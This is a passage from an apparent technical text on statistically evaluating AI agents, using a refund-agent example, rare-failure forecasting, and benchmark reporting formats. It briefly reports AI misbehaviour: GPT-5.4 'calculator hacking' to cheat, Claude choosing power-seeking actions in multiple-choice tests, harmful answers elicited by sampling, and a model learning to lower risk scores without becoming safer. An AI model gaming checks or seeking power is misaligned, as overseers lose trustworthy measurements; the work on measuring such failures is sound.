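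Exactly 12 of the 2,000 runs are of a kind that appears only once, so a run removed at random has a 0.6% chance of being of a kind not seen among the other 1,999. The next run should be of a new kind about as often. If kind *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once in *N* runs is the sum of *N* × *pᵢ* × (1 − *pᵢ*)ᴺ⁻¹ over all kinds. Divided by *N*, this is exactly the expected chance of meeting a new kind after *N* − 1 runs.

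The estimate is rough, since the 12 could easily have been 8 or 16, which would give 0.4% or 0.8%. It also depends on how she sorts the runs. If her scorers had put all 12 odd cases under "other", that would count as one kind seen 12 times, and the estimate would fall to zero. If they had treated every difference in wording as a new kind, it would be close to 100%. The estimate also doesn't measure severity. Out of 100,000 further runs, about 600 should show kinds of behaviour that are missing from her list, but these could all be harmless, such as odd greetings, or include something serious, such as a deleted database.

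Above all, the further runs must come from the same source as the first 2,000. Suppose the developer gives the system an email tool, which it uses in 10% of runs, and 20% of those runs show something new. The chance that a run shows an unseen kind of behaviour is then 0.9 × 0.6% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.54%, more than four times the 0.6% estimate. She couldn't have predicted this from the original runs, because the system couldn't send email in any of them. New users can have a similar effect. If one of them discovers a prompt that triggers a rare behaviour and shares it, the behaviour can quickly become common. A new version of the model may have entirely different rare behaviours, so the old count doesn't apply to it.

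Repeated prompts also break the condition. If the 2,000 runs were 200 prompts with ten runs each, a behaviour that one prompt reliably triggers would appear ten times and not be counted among the behaviours seen once, so the estimate would be too low. Before release, all the runs come from the evaluator's own scenario generator, so the 0.6% applies to what that generator would produce next. She can't make the same estimate for customers until she has a random sample of their conversations.

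## Testing a declared space with a limited number of runs

The refund agent's specification has 3,072 cells, and the shop might be able to afford 3,000 test conversations. How the evaluator should use those conversations depends on what she wants to claim.

If she only wants to show that the agent can overpay, she should test wherever she expects trouble, and she can stop at the first overpayment. For Claim B, that the agent pays at least 95% of the refunds it is allowed to pay, she should pick conversations at random according to the declared weights. About 2,700 of the 3,000 conversations would involve a refund the agent is allowed to pay. If it pays 97% of those, the 95% confidence interval runs from 96.4% to 97.6%, which supports the claim. Claim A, that the agent never exceeds the $200 limit without approval, is an absence claim, so runs without a violation can only put an upper bound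 on how often the agent exceeds the limit without approval.

### What a clean set of runs shows

Suppose the agent overpays with probability *p* in a random conversation. The chance that *n* independent conversations include no overpayment is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If all *n* runs are clean, the 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance exactly 5%, since any higher rate would have produced at least one overpayment more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

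*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. This limit applies to one behaviour that the evaluator has named and can recognise, whereas the Good–Turing estimate is about behaviours nobody has seen yet.

For 3,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.1%. At that rate, a shop with 100,000 refund requests a day could still make 100 overpayments a day. To lower the limit to one overpayment a day, the evaluator would need 300,000 clean runs.

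Small batches are still useful for finding obvious faults. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, screens changes to its customer-service agents with batches of 100 simulated conversations. Each batch takes less than ten minutes. A batch with no failures would show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. But the screening caught failed tool calls and a configuration that lacked the component for reading tool calls. Faults like these can show up within a few conversations.

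The 3/*n* rule requires independent runs, so it is also weakened by the lack of varied wordings that Jo and Wilson criticise in benchmarks. If the refund evaluator wrote 30 customer messages and ran each 100 times, she would have 3,000 runs but only 30 independent messages. If the agent's mistakes depend entirely on wording, her upper limit on the error rate is about 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

The rule also requires test conversations that resemble real ones. To get them, OpenAI takes real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). OpenAI now uses this method alongside red-teaming and targeted tests, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

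Before looking at how GPT-5.4 behaved in use, the researchers predicted how often it would misbehave in each of 20 ways. Across these predictions and similar ones made in hindsight for two earlier models, predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But they predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking", a form of cheating, per 100,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that responded differently. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

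A confidence interval doesn't account for this kind of error. Nubank replaces any tool that changes records with a mock version that returns artificial replies in the correct format, so its simulations don't test the tool's side effects or delays. If the refund evaluator did the same, her mock approvals service would never return a blank reply unless she programmed it to.

### A failure that the average hides

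In the refund specification, about 0.05% of conversations have a total above $200, no approval on record and a blank reply from the approvals service. Suppose the agent pays in 40% of these and never overpays otherwise. Its overall failure rate is 0.05% × 40% = 0.02%, well below the 0.1% limit. The chance that 3,000 random runs include no overpayment is 0.9998³⁰⁰⁰, or about 55%. So the evaluator would probably see no overpayments, although the large shop would overpay about 20 times a day. The shop could lose far more if customers found a way to cause the blank reply, since the declared weights would no longer apply.

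In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found clusters of failures like this in real models. They took problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and varied the names and numbers to get about 100,000 versions of each. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures by gpt-oss-20b (a small open model from OpenAI) occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Single values accounted for 86% and 81% of the failures in two examples with other models, and nobody would have guessed any of the three values in advance.

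Running every cell once isn't enough to find such failures. One clean run only shows, with 95% confidence, that the cell's failure rate is at most 95%. Fifty clean runs lower that limit to about 5.8%, but fifty runs in each of the 3,072 cells would take 153,600 conversations. If all of them were clean, the 5.8% limit would apply to every cell at once, because any cell with a higher failure rate would have had more than a 95% chance of failing at least once in its fifty runs.

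Repeated runs can also reveal failures that a single answer to each prompt would miss. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests that used no tricks to get around their safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. The number of samples can also change how the models rank. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to no more requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but with 10,000 it gave harmful answers to more requests.

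### Choosing how many runs each group gets

In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the space into groups, chooses how many runs each group gets, and combines the results using the groups' weights. For the refund agent, she could group conversations by the state of the approvals service:

| Approvals service | Weight | Runs in proportion to weight | Upper limit if clean | Equal runs | Upper limit if clean |
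| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers at once | 97% | 2,910 | 0.10% | 750 | 0.40% |
| Answers on the second try | 2% | 60 | 4.9% | 750 | 0.40% |
| Returns an error every time | 0.5% | 15 | 18% | 750 | 0.40% |
| Returns a blank reply | 0.5% | 15 | 18% | 750 | 0.40% |

With equal groups, about 79 of the 750 blank-reply conversations would involve a total above $200 and no approval, and the agent would overpay in about 31 of them. The evaluator would almost certainly notice the problem. But the result for ordinary conversations would be weaker. If no failures occurred in the equal groups, the upper limit on the overall rate would be 97% × 0.40%, or about 0.39%, almost four times the limit from runs allocated in proportion to weight. For Claim A, this tradeoff is probably worthwhile, because a failure counts against the claim wherever it occurs.

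Extra runs in a group won't reveal a failure if none of them include the condition that causes it, such as a blank reply that the evaluator hadn't thought to list.

### Testing combinations of settings

Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, includes every combination of a small number of settings in at least one test. The refund agent has five factors with four levels each and a sixth, the attachment, with three. Any two of the four-level factors have 16 pairs of levels, and the attachment has 12 pairs with each of the others, so there are 10 × 16 + 5 × 12 = 220 pairs. Each conversation includes 15 of them, one for each choice of two factors. Covering all 220 takes at least 16 conversations, because a conversation can include only one of the 16 pairs for any two four-level factors. It usually takes a few more.

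These few tests can find many faults that depend on one or two settings, such as an agent that crashes whenever a customer attaches a PDF while the approvals service is down. But the blank-reply failure depends on three settings. Tests that cover every pair of settings might include only one conversation that meets all three conditions, or none, and one such conversation would miss the failure 60% of the time.

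Covering every combination of three levels would take at least 64 conversations. At least six of these would meet the conditions for the blank-reply failure, because two ranges of totals are above $200 and there are three ways to lack an approval. The chance of at least one overpayment in six such conversations is 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95%. In this example, the 64 conversations are therefore more likely to reveal the failure than 3,000 random ones. But they could miss a failure that depends on four settings, and they can't be used to estimate how often the agent fails in use, because they aren't chosen according to the weights.

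### Searching for failures and still getting a rate

An adaptive search uses early results to decide what to test next. Red-teamers do this, as do programs that rewrite prompts until one gets past a model's safeguards. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that automated red-teaming shows where a model fails but not how often, because the search moves away from the original distribution of prompts.

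An evaluator can correct for this with importance sampling. Suppose she puts half of her 3,000 runs into the group that makes up 0.05% of conversations and contains the blank-reply failure. The agent overpays in about 600 of those 1,500 runs (40%). Because she tested the group 1,000 times as often as it occurs, each overpayment counts as only 1/1,000 of a failure. Her estimate is 600 × 0.001 / 3,000 = 0.02%, the correct overall rate.

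To do this, she needs to know which group to test more often. Kim and colleagues use a program to find such groups. It starts with random values, checks which values the failures share, uses those values more often in the next batch, and repeats. It then uses importance sampling to estimate the failure rate. For one model and problem, random sampling needed 156 times as many runs to give an equally precise estimate. This difference matters when failures are rare, because estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes about ten million random runs. The method also found differences between models that all had more than 99.9% accuracy, with failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061% on the same problem.

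The program can't change the values until a run has failed. If the refund evaluator started from the declared weights, a batch of 500 runs would have only about a 10% chance of including the blank-reply failure. If she instead started by giving equal probability to the levels within each factor, about 9% of runs would meet the failure's three conditions, and 100 runs would have a 98% chance of including an overpayment. Even so, a search that finds one cluster of failures early may use too few runs elsewhere to find another. Kim and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing in runs from the original distribution, but they report results only for models and problems with enough failures to measure.

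Eshra and colleagues' method, RareTrap, scores how severe each response is, so it can make progress before any failure occurs. It keeps the prompts with the most severe responses, looks for similar prompts with responses at least as severe, and repeats until some reach the failure threshold. Suppose it keeps the worst 10% three times, and 20% of the final prompts reach the threshold. The estimated failure rate is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02%.

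Eshra and colleagues used RareTrap to measure how often models write far too much or repeat themselves endlessly. They found severe cases in ten open models and excessively long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes with as few as 200 test prompts. But the prompts were token strings generated by a program with the help of another language model, and the estimated rates varied considerably with the choice of that model. The researchers say their figures are for controlled comparisons and don't estimate how often a behaviour will occur in deployment. The method would also be hard to apply to the refund agent, which either exceeds the limit or doesn't, unless the evaluator could measure how close it came.

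### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Sometimes even a long search finds nothing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small test which failures would appear when people used a model far more. Their method extends results to rarer prompts, rather than to harder tasks as response curves do.

An evaluator can estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the behaviour being tested for. A prompt that fails to get instructions for making chlorine gas may still have a 0.01% chance of success each time it is run. These small probabilities differ between prompts, so the evaluator can learn from them even if every answer she sees is harmless.

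The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume one called the Gumbel. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. If *S*(ψ) is the share of prompts with a higher score, the Gumbel pattern implies that, for high scores,

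log *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*.

A straight line fitted to the ten highest scores in the test gives estimates of *a* and *b*. One prompt in *n* scores above ψ = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*, the point where *S*(ψ) = 1/*n*. Extending the line to a larger *n* gives the forecast.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability *p* of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Then −log *p* falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If the straight-line trend continues, it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. One prompt in 10,000 would have an elicitation probability of at least 0.56% (−log *p* = 5.2), and one in 100,000 would have at least 2.1% (−log *p* = 3.9). An evaluator who took one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would probably have seen nothing harmful, yet the worst of 100,000 prompts should elicit a harmful answer about one time in fifty.

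The main experiments concerned 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts meant to get information about it from versions of Claude. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts and checked them against much larger sets. They also tried a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, where 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten:

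| Forecast | Line through the highest scores | Bell curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest elicitation probability in the larger set | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, with one answer per prompt | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, which is far too large if the evaluator needs to know whether a failure will happen once a year or once a week. The forecasts are more useful as warnings, because they underestimated the highest elicitation probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted that some prompt would succeed more than half the time.

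Jones and colleagues also forecast how often Claude would choose power-seeking or other misaligned actions under 100,000 different system prompts. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, and by 14 on questions where no prompt in the small test had made that answer the more likely one. They note that the questions were multiple-choice, and that the answers might not reflect what the model does when it isn't choosing from a list.

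The test prompts must come from the same source as the prompts the model receives in use. These experiments met that condition because the same model wrote all the prompts from the same instructions. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who read the tested model's answers and change tactics, as a real attacker would. Their larger sets of prompts were also at most about 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas a popular model receives billions of prompts.

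Even when both sets come from the same source, the forecast can be far too low. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested it on real user prompts labeled toxic in a public dataset, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60.

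Jones and colleagues trace the errors to three causes. With only ten points the line is noisy, and the way they place the points tends to make the forecast too high, which may be why they underestimated only a third of the time. The true pattern may also curve away from the straight line in either direction. The small test may also lack a rare kind of prompt that scores much higher than the rest, in which case the line describes only the common prompts and the forecast is too low. This would happen with the blank-reply failure if none of the test conversations included a blank reply. The scores would all come from conversations the agent handles well, and no line through them could predict the overpayments.

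Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to fine-tune the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. They had designed the game so that the original forecast would usually fail, and they have not tried the method on models with more than 8 billion parameters. They warn that a model can learn to lower its risk scores without becoming safer, so evaluators should also check it with measurements that weren't used in training. Evaluators would also have to evaluate the fine-tuned model as a new subject.

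Angell and colleagues estimate the elicitation probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the model directly would take. They alter the model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then use importance sampling to calculate how often the original would give them. They report that estimates for one set of requests, extended with extreme value theory, accurately predicted average and worst-case harm on requests they hadn't tested. But they found that innocuous changes in wording could shift the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Outside evaluators can't use the method on most commercial models because it requires access to the model's internal workings.

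### Ruling a behaviour out

However many clean runs the evaluator has, 3/*n* never reaches zero. She also can't test every possible situation, as she could in the program-repair example, because the refund agent is too variable and could face too many of them.

The shop can instead make overpayment impossible by changing the payment tool. Before each payment, the tool adds up the refunds on the order. If the new total would exceed $200, it refuses to pay unless the approvals system has a manager's approval for that total. The subject of the evaluation then has to include the payment software, which is much easier to check than the language model. The rule has only eight cases (a total within or above the limit, with approval absent, pending, refused or granted), and the software always handles a given case the same way.

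An engineer could also prove mathematically that the code follows the rule for every possible amount. This would cover untested cases, but the proof would rely on assumptions about how the software runs. Suppose an order already has $100 in refunds, and the customer opens two conversations and asks for another $100 in each. If both payments reach the tool at the same moment, each check may find $100 already paid, calculate a new total of $200 and approve the payment, which brings the actual total to $300. A proof that assumed one payment at a time would miss this error, as would the declared tests, which all involve a single conversation. To prevent this, the software has to lock the order until each payment is complete. The agent must also be unable to pay without using the tool or to record an approval itself.

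Enforcement works only for behaviours that a program can recognise before they take effect. A program can add up refunds, but it can't reliably tell whether the agent is about to mislead a customer about the returns policy. If the shop wants assurance about that, the evaluator should instead make a claim about how often it happens, such as "the agent misleads customers in at most 0.1% of conversations under the declared weights". She could support this claim with 3,000 independent runs in which her scorers find no misleading answers, provided they can recognise one.

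## Reporting the result and applying it to deployment

Suppose the evaluator of the refund agent has run 3,000 test conversations, picked at random under the declared weights. The agent never exceeded the $200 limit without approval, and it paid 97% of the refunds it was allowed to pay. The shop's manager wants to tell the board that "the agent is safe". A board member could take this to cover voice recordings, next year's model or the company's laptop shop, none of which the evaluator tested.

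### The claim sentence

The evaluator could give the manager this statement instead:

> In 3,000 independent test conversations, sampled under the pilot weights, support agent 3.2 (September 2026 model, instruction set 14) never refunded more than $200 in total on an order without a manager's approval. With 95% confidence, it would exceed that limit without approval in fewer than 0.1% of such conversations. It paid 97% of the refunds it was allowed to pay (95% interval: 96.4% to 97.6%). These figures cover written conversations in English with one customer, at most 20 messages and orders of up to $2,000. They exclude voice recordings and anything the specification doesn't mention. They apply from 1 November 2026 to 31 January 2027, or until the model, instructions, tools or refund limit changes, whichever comes first.

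Each part prevents a particular mistake:

| Part | Mistake a reader could make without it |
| --- | --- |
| Subject | Assuming that version 3.3 has passed the same test |
| Space | Trusting the agent with a $5,000 order |
| Weights | Expecting the same rates at the laptop shop |
| Bound | Believing that the agent can't overpay |
| Exclusions | Connecting a voice service without a new test |
| Period | Citing the result next summer |

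These results support Claim B, that the agent pays at least 95% of the refunds it may pay, but not Claim A, that it never exceeds the limit without approval. The evaluator should report Claim A as unresolved and give the 0.1% bound beside it, rather than replace the claim with the bound. The manager can use the bound to decide whether to pay for a payment tool that enforces the limit.

Somebody will shorten the statement for a slide, so the evaluator should write the short version herself: "No unauthorised refunds in 3,000 written test conversations; true rate probably below 0.1%; valid to January 2027 for version 3.2." This version leaves out the weights and most of the exclusions, so it should link to the full text.

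### Detail that an average removes

Readers may also need results that a single figure can't give them. Brett Reynolds of Humber Polytechnic explains why in *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, published in July 2026. Suppose an evaluator scores the same *N* test items before and after some change, such as a new prompt, and the score of item *i* changes by δᵢ. She can summarise the changes in two ways:

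average change = (1/*N*) × Σ δᵢ

item instability = (1/*N*) × Σ |δᵢ|

Reynolds constructs three sets of 100 items, each with an average change of zero. In the first, no item's score changes. In the second, 50 items improve by 0.20 and 50 get worse by 0.20, so the instability is 0.20. In the third, no score changes, but ten items have an expected loss of 0.80 both before and after the change. Instability distinguishes the second set from the others, but it is zero for both the first and the third. Telling those two apart requires reporting the losses themselves, because a system that keeps making the same serious mistakes can also be perfectly stable.

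The second pattern occurs in real data. Reynolds cites work by Zhang and colleagues, who added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and made 32 comparisons between models and benchmarks. The median size of the average change was 0.7 percentage points, while the median instability was 6.8 points. The comparisons share questions and related models, so the 32 results are not independent.

An update to the refund agent could fix overpayments after blank replies but cause just as many when customers attach a PDF, leaving the overall rate unchanged. The evaluator should therefore keep the result and factor levels of every conversation, along with the message the conversation was based on. If the transcripts contain customers' details, she can let an auditor inspect them privately.

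### Studies that never meet

Decisions about deployment often rest on several studies by different people. A developer tests a model, a customer tests how well its staff catch errors, and someone combines the two results. Reynolds argues that evidence for each step is not automatically evidence for the combination. To check whether two studies fit together, he describes each end of an inference in five fields. Here are the fields for a developer's legal benchmark and a law firm's planned use of a research assistant built on the same model:

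| Field | Benchmark | Planned use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object | One build of the model | The model, a legal search index, instructions and review by a lawyer |
| Population | New questions written from the same templates | Two kinds of research request from the firm's logs |
| Conditions | Fixed prompt and settings, with the legal texts supplied | The firm's database and written review procedure |
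| Outcome | A correct answer | A serious defect left in the final memo |
| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

All five fields differ, even though the developer and the firm could both call this "legal work". For each difference, somebody has to either measure its effect or provide evidence that it doesn't matter.

Suppose a model answers 90% of benchmark questions correctly, and a separate study finds that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from an application that searches a legal database. These results don't imply that only one final memo in 1,000 will be defective. Multiplying the two error rates to get that figure assumes that 10% of drafts are wrong and that lawyers miss 1% of those, but the 10% is a share of benchmark questions and the 1% covers only invented citations.

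Now suppose the application fails to find a controlling case (one the court has to follow) on 20% of requests. The citations in the draft are all real, so nothing in it shows that a case is missing, and the review procedure doesn't include a search for newer cases. Then 200 of every 1,000 memos are defective. Both studies are still correct, because the benchmark supplied the legal texts and so never tested searching, and the review study counted only invented citations.

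Reynolds's percentages are hypothetical, but he cites a similar real case. Sellers advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. When Magesh and colleagues tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, both hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. The Thomson Reuters tool also gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

The firm could fill the gap by having lawyers list the controlling cases for each request before they see the application's draft. It would then count missing cases as defects and require reviewers to check for them. The firm would learn about its own memos this way, but the benchmark would be no more relevant to them.

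### Studies that meet but still don't combine

Combining two studies can give a wrong answer even when they match in all five fields. Suppose researchers give the same 1,000 requests to two systems, and the one with the higher benchmark score produces fewer defective drafts. Lawyers then review all the drafts and catch 90% of the defective ones.

Reynolds describes a case like this in which the systems fail in different ways. The low-scoring system mostly invents citations, which reviewers easily notice. The high-scoring system mostly leaves out cases, which they don't. With some illustrative numbers, the result could look like this:

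| System | Defective drafts | Caught in review | Left in final memos | Expected at a 90% catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low score | 450 | 441 | 9 | 45 |
| High score | 50 | 9 | 41 | 5 |

The reviewers caught 450 of the 500 defective drafts, so the 90% figure is accurate. But anyone who applied it to the high-scoring system would expect 5 defective memos to remain after review, when 41 actually do. That makes this system the worse choice after review, despite its better benchmark score.

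In general, let *B* be the benchmark score, *D* the state of the draft and *Z* the state of the final memo. The probability of each final outcome, given the score, is

*P*(*Z* | *B*) = Σ *P*(*Z* | *D* = *d*, *B*) × *P*(*D* = *d* | *B*),

where the sum runs over the possible states *d* of the draft. The first study estimates *P*(*D* | *B*). The second gives *P*(*Z* | *D*), an average over all the systems, but the formula needs *P*(*Z* | *D*, *B*). The average is a safe substitute if the score tells us nothing more about the final memo once we know the state of the draft. In the example it tells us a lot, because it indicates which kind of defect the draft is likely to have.

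One could object that "defective draft" was too coarse a description, and that recording the kind of defect would have revealed a mismatch between the studies. Reynolds agrees and recommends this fix. It works if the reviewers recorded the kind of defect when they marked the drafts. If they kept only the 90% figure, someone has to review the drafts again.

This second failure is harder to find than the first, because a clerk can compare five fields, but only someone who knows how legal research goes wrong would think to ask whether reviewers catch all defects equally well.

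### Testing the use directly

The law firm can avoid most of these problems by testing its own workflow. Reynolds gives an example, with invented results, of an employment-law group in Ontario. The group wants to use the assistant for two kinds of question: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice of dismissal is reasonable.

It takes 200 requests of each kind from later client files that it hasn't used in development. Two lawyers list the controlling authorities for each request before the assistant runs. The assistant then writes one draft with ordinary search results and another with irrelevant cases inserted near the top of the results, and different lawyers review the two drafts. A final memo is defective if a cited source can't be found, a cited passage doesn't support the point it's cited for, or a controlling authority is missing.

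The group decides in advance that it will accept a use if the 95% upper limit on the defect rate is below 3% and no final memo has a citation that doesn't lead to a source. It will reject the use if the lower limit is above 3% or any final memo has such a citation. Any other result is unresolved.

| Request and search results | Defective final memos | 95% limit | Citations that lead nowhere | Verdict |
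| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Termination clause, ordinary | 1 of 200 | Upper 2.35% | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 2 of 200 | Upper 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, ordinary | 18 of 200 | Lower 5.90% | 2 | Defeated |
| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 24 of 200 | Lower 8.41% | 3 | Defeated |
| Any request, later model or database | Not tested | None | Not tested | Unresolved |

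One more defective memo changes the verdict on termination clauses from supported to unresolved. The group should not pool those two rows, even though 3 defects in 400 memos would give an upper limit of about 1.9%. The 400 memos come from only 200 requests, and pooling would hide the effect of irrelevant cases, which the second draft was meant to show.

These verdicts didn't depend on the developer's benchmark score. Every request went to the same assistant, so the score was the same for all of them and couldn't explain which memos failed. Reynolds calls this replacement, because direct evidence from the workplace makes the longer argument from the benchmark unnecessary. To find out whether benchmark scores predict defects, the group would have to test several systems on the same requests. Reynolds distinguishes both cases from convergence, where separate studies support the same claim without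 using each other's results.

Even with a supported verdict, the group has to weigh lawyers' time, confidentiality and professional duties before deciding whether to use the assistant. It also has to compare other policies, such as letting the assistant suggest searches without drafting memos. The 3% tolerance was itself a choice about how much harm to accept, which no benchmark could have determined.

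Small firms may not be able to afford 400 requests with independent lists of authorities. Reynolds suggests that they check some closed files, run the assistant alongside ordinary work without using its memos, and log incidents. These checks would support only a narrower, conditional use, and the firms should record rare failures and missing authorities as unresolved.

### The thirteen-part declaration

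Reynolds asks evaluators to complete a "projectibility declaration" before they open the final test data. (*Projectibility*, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, concerns whether a pattern in observed cases is a sound basis for conclusions about unobserved ones.) The declaration has thirteen fields. For the refund agent, the entries might be:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Source observations | Payment records and transcripts from 3,000 test conversations |
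| Target | The shop's customer conversations within the declared limits |
| Object | Support agent 3.2 with its model, instructions and tools |
| Unit and population | One conversation, sampled under the pilot weights |
| Conditions | Default settings; mock payment and approvals services |
| Outcome and loss | Unauthorised refunds and unpaid valid refunds, reported separately |
| Period | Tests in October 2026; claim for November 2026 to January 2027 |
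| Defeaters (differences that could change the result) | Real services that fail in new ways; customers who learn to cause a blank reply |
| Evidence design | A trial with the real services; extra runs with blank replies |
| Decision rule | Claim A: defeated by one violation, and unresolved after any number of clean runs. Claim B: supported if the whole 95% interval is above 95%, defeated if it is all below, otherwise unresolved |
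| Interface (relation to other studies) | Direct test of the shop's use; doesn't rely on the developer's benchmark |
| Transmission (what to carry into any later study) | Results for each state of the approvals service; a record of which conversations share a message |
| Update trigger | A change to the model, instructions, tools or refund limit |

The specification already contains much of this. The main additions are the defeaters, the rule for an unclear result and the two fields about other studies. The defeaters are probably the most useful, because they require the evaluator to say in advance how her result could mislead the shop. Here, the mock services are a weakness she can test before launch.

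Reynolds acknowledges that an evaluator can fill in all thirteen fields and still have poor evidence. He also says that nobody has yet compared evaluators' decisions with and without the audit, so its benefits are reasonable to expect but untested.

### Three reporting formats

*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) presents a 27-question form from Meta for reporting evaluations. The questions cover who made an evaluation, what it measures, how its data are organised, how it works and how reliable it is. In the section on scope, evaluators state the capabilities and properties they test and the kinds of input and output, such as text or images. Elsewhere they state the evaluation's purpose and known limitations.

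A completed factsheet can warn readers against a bad inference. The example for MT-Bench, an 80-question conversation test, states that the test isn't suitable for assessing safety. But a factsheet describes a test, not a claim about a particular system. The form has no separate place for the weights of a target population, an agent's permissions or an expiry date. The laptop shop could therefore still use the 97% as its own result, even if the refund test had a complete factsheet.

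*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) instead collects information that others have already published. Its website combines about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. A card shows which part of a benchmark and which scoring rule each score comes from. It can also list intended users, limitations and out-of-scope uses, and it flags missing settings and disagreements between sources. This can help someone compare models. On the benchmark MMLU-Pro, for example, two organisations reported scores of 20.9% and 61.8% under the same model name, Llama 3.2.

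The collection also shows that evaluators usually omit information needed to repeat their tests. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, they left out at least one basic setting. For tests of agents, they never reported the plan and limits under which the agent worked. Those limits help define the possibility space, since an agent allowed 40 tool calls may succeed where one allowed 10 fails.

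The median benchmark scored 10.7% for documentation, equivalent to three of the 28 fields. This figure probably exaggerates how poorly benchmark builders document their work, because it seems to depend largely on which benchmarks the system had matched to a detailed description. The system had matched only 211 of the 635. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the rest 11%.

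Reuel and colleagues' cards include decisions that evaluators make before a run only if these appear in published material, and the field for a link to an advance plan was empty on every card in the collection. The cards also don't cover whether a score is good enough for a particular use. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers could present a complete card as proof of a good evaluation, when it shows only that the documentation is complete.

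The third format is for systems already in use. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "evaluation contract" for comparing systems using incident reports or other operating records. Its main example is automated driving. US regulators collect crash reports, but several reports may describe the same crash, and a company whose cars drive more miles has more chances to crash.

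The contract requires evaluators to define the capability they are comparing, the opportunities for failure, the operating conditions, and how events enter the records. They must also state who has access to the data and how they chose the comparison. The definition of an opportunity can change the result. Suppose two shops use the refund agent for a month:

| | Gift shop | Laptop shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
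| Unauthorised refunds | 12 | 9 |
| Conversations | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Rate per conversation | 0.024% | 0.090% |
| Conversations with a total above $200 and no approval | 5,250 | 6,000 |
| Rate per such conversation | 0.23% | 0.15% |

The laptop shop has fewer unauthorised refunds than the other shop but a higher rate per conversation. Its rate is lower than the other shop's if we count only conversations in which granting the customer's request would break the rule. This second rate is the best guide to how well the agent follows the rule, while the rate per conversation is more useful for predicting a shop's losses. With only 12 and 9 unauthorised refunds, the difference between the shops on this second rate could be due to chance.

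The contract doesn't require an error bound, a decision rule or an expiry date. Lin and colleagues describe it as conceptual and leave its practical use to future work.

| Format | Scope it records | Main omissions | Evidence offered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eval Factsheets, from Bordes and colleagues | Capabilities, properties, inputs, outputs, purpose, limitations | Target weights, permissions, expiry | Three examples completed by the designers |
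| Evaluation Cards, from Reuel and colleagues | Tasks, intended users, limitations, out-of-scope uses | Unpublished plans, fitness for a particular use | A survey of published results, and interviews with 12 people |
| Evaluation contract, from Lin and colleagues | Capability, opportunities for failure, operating conditions, data collection | Error bounds, decision rule, expiry | An argument from the case of automated driving |

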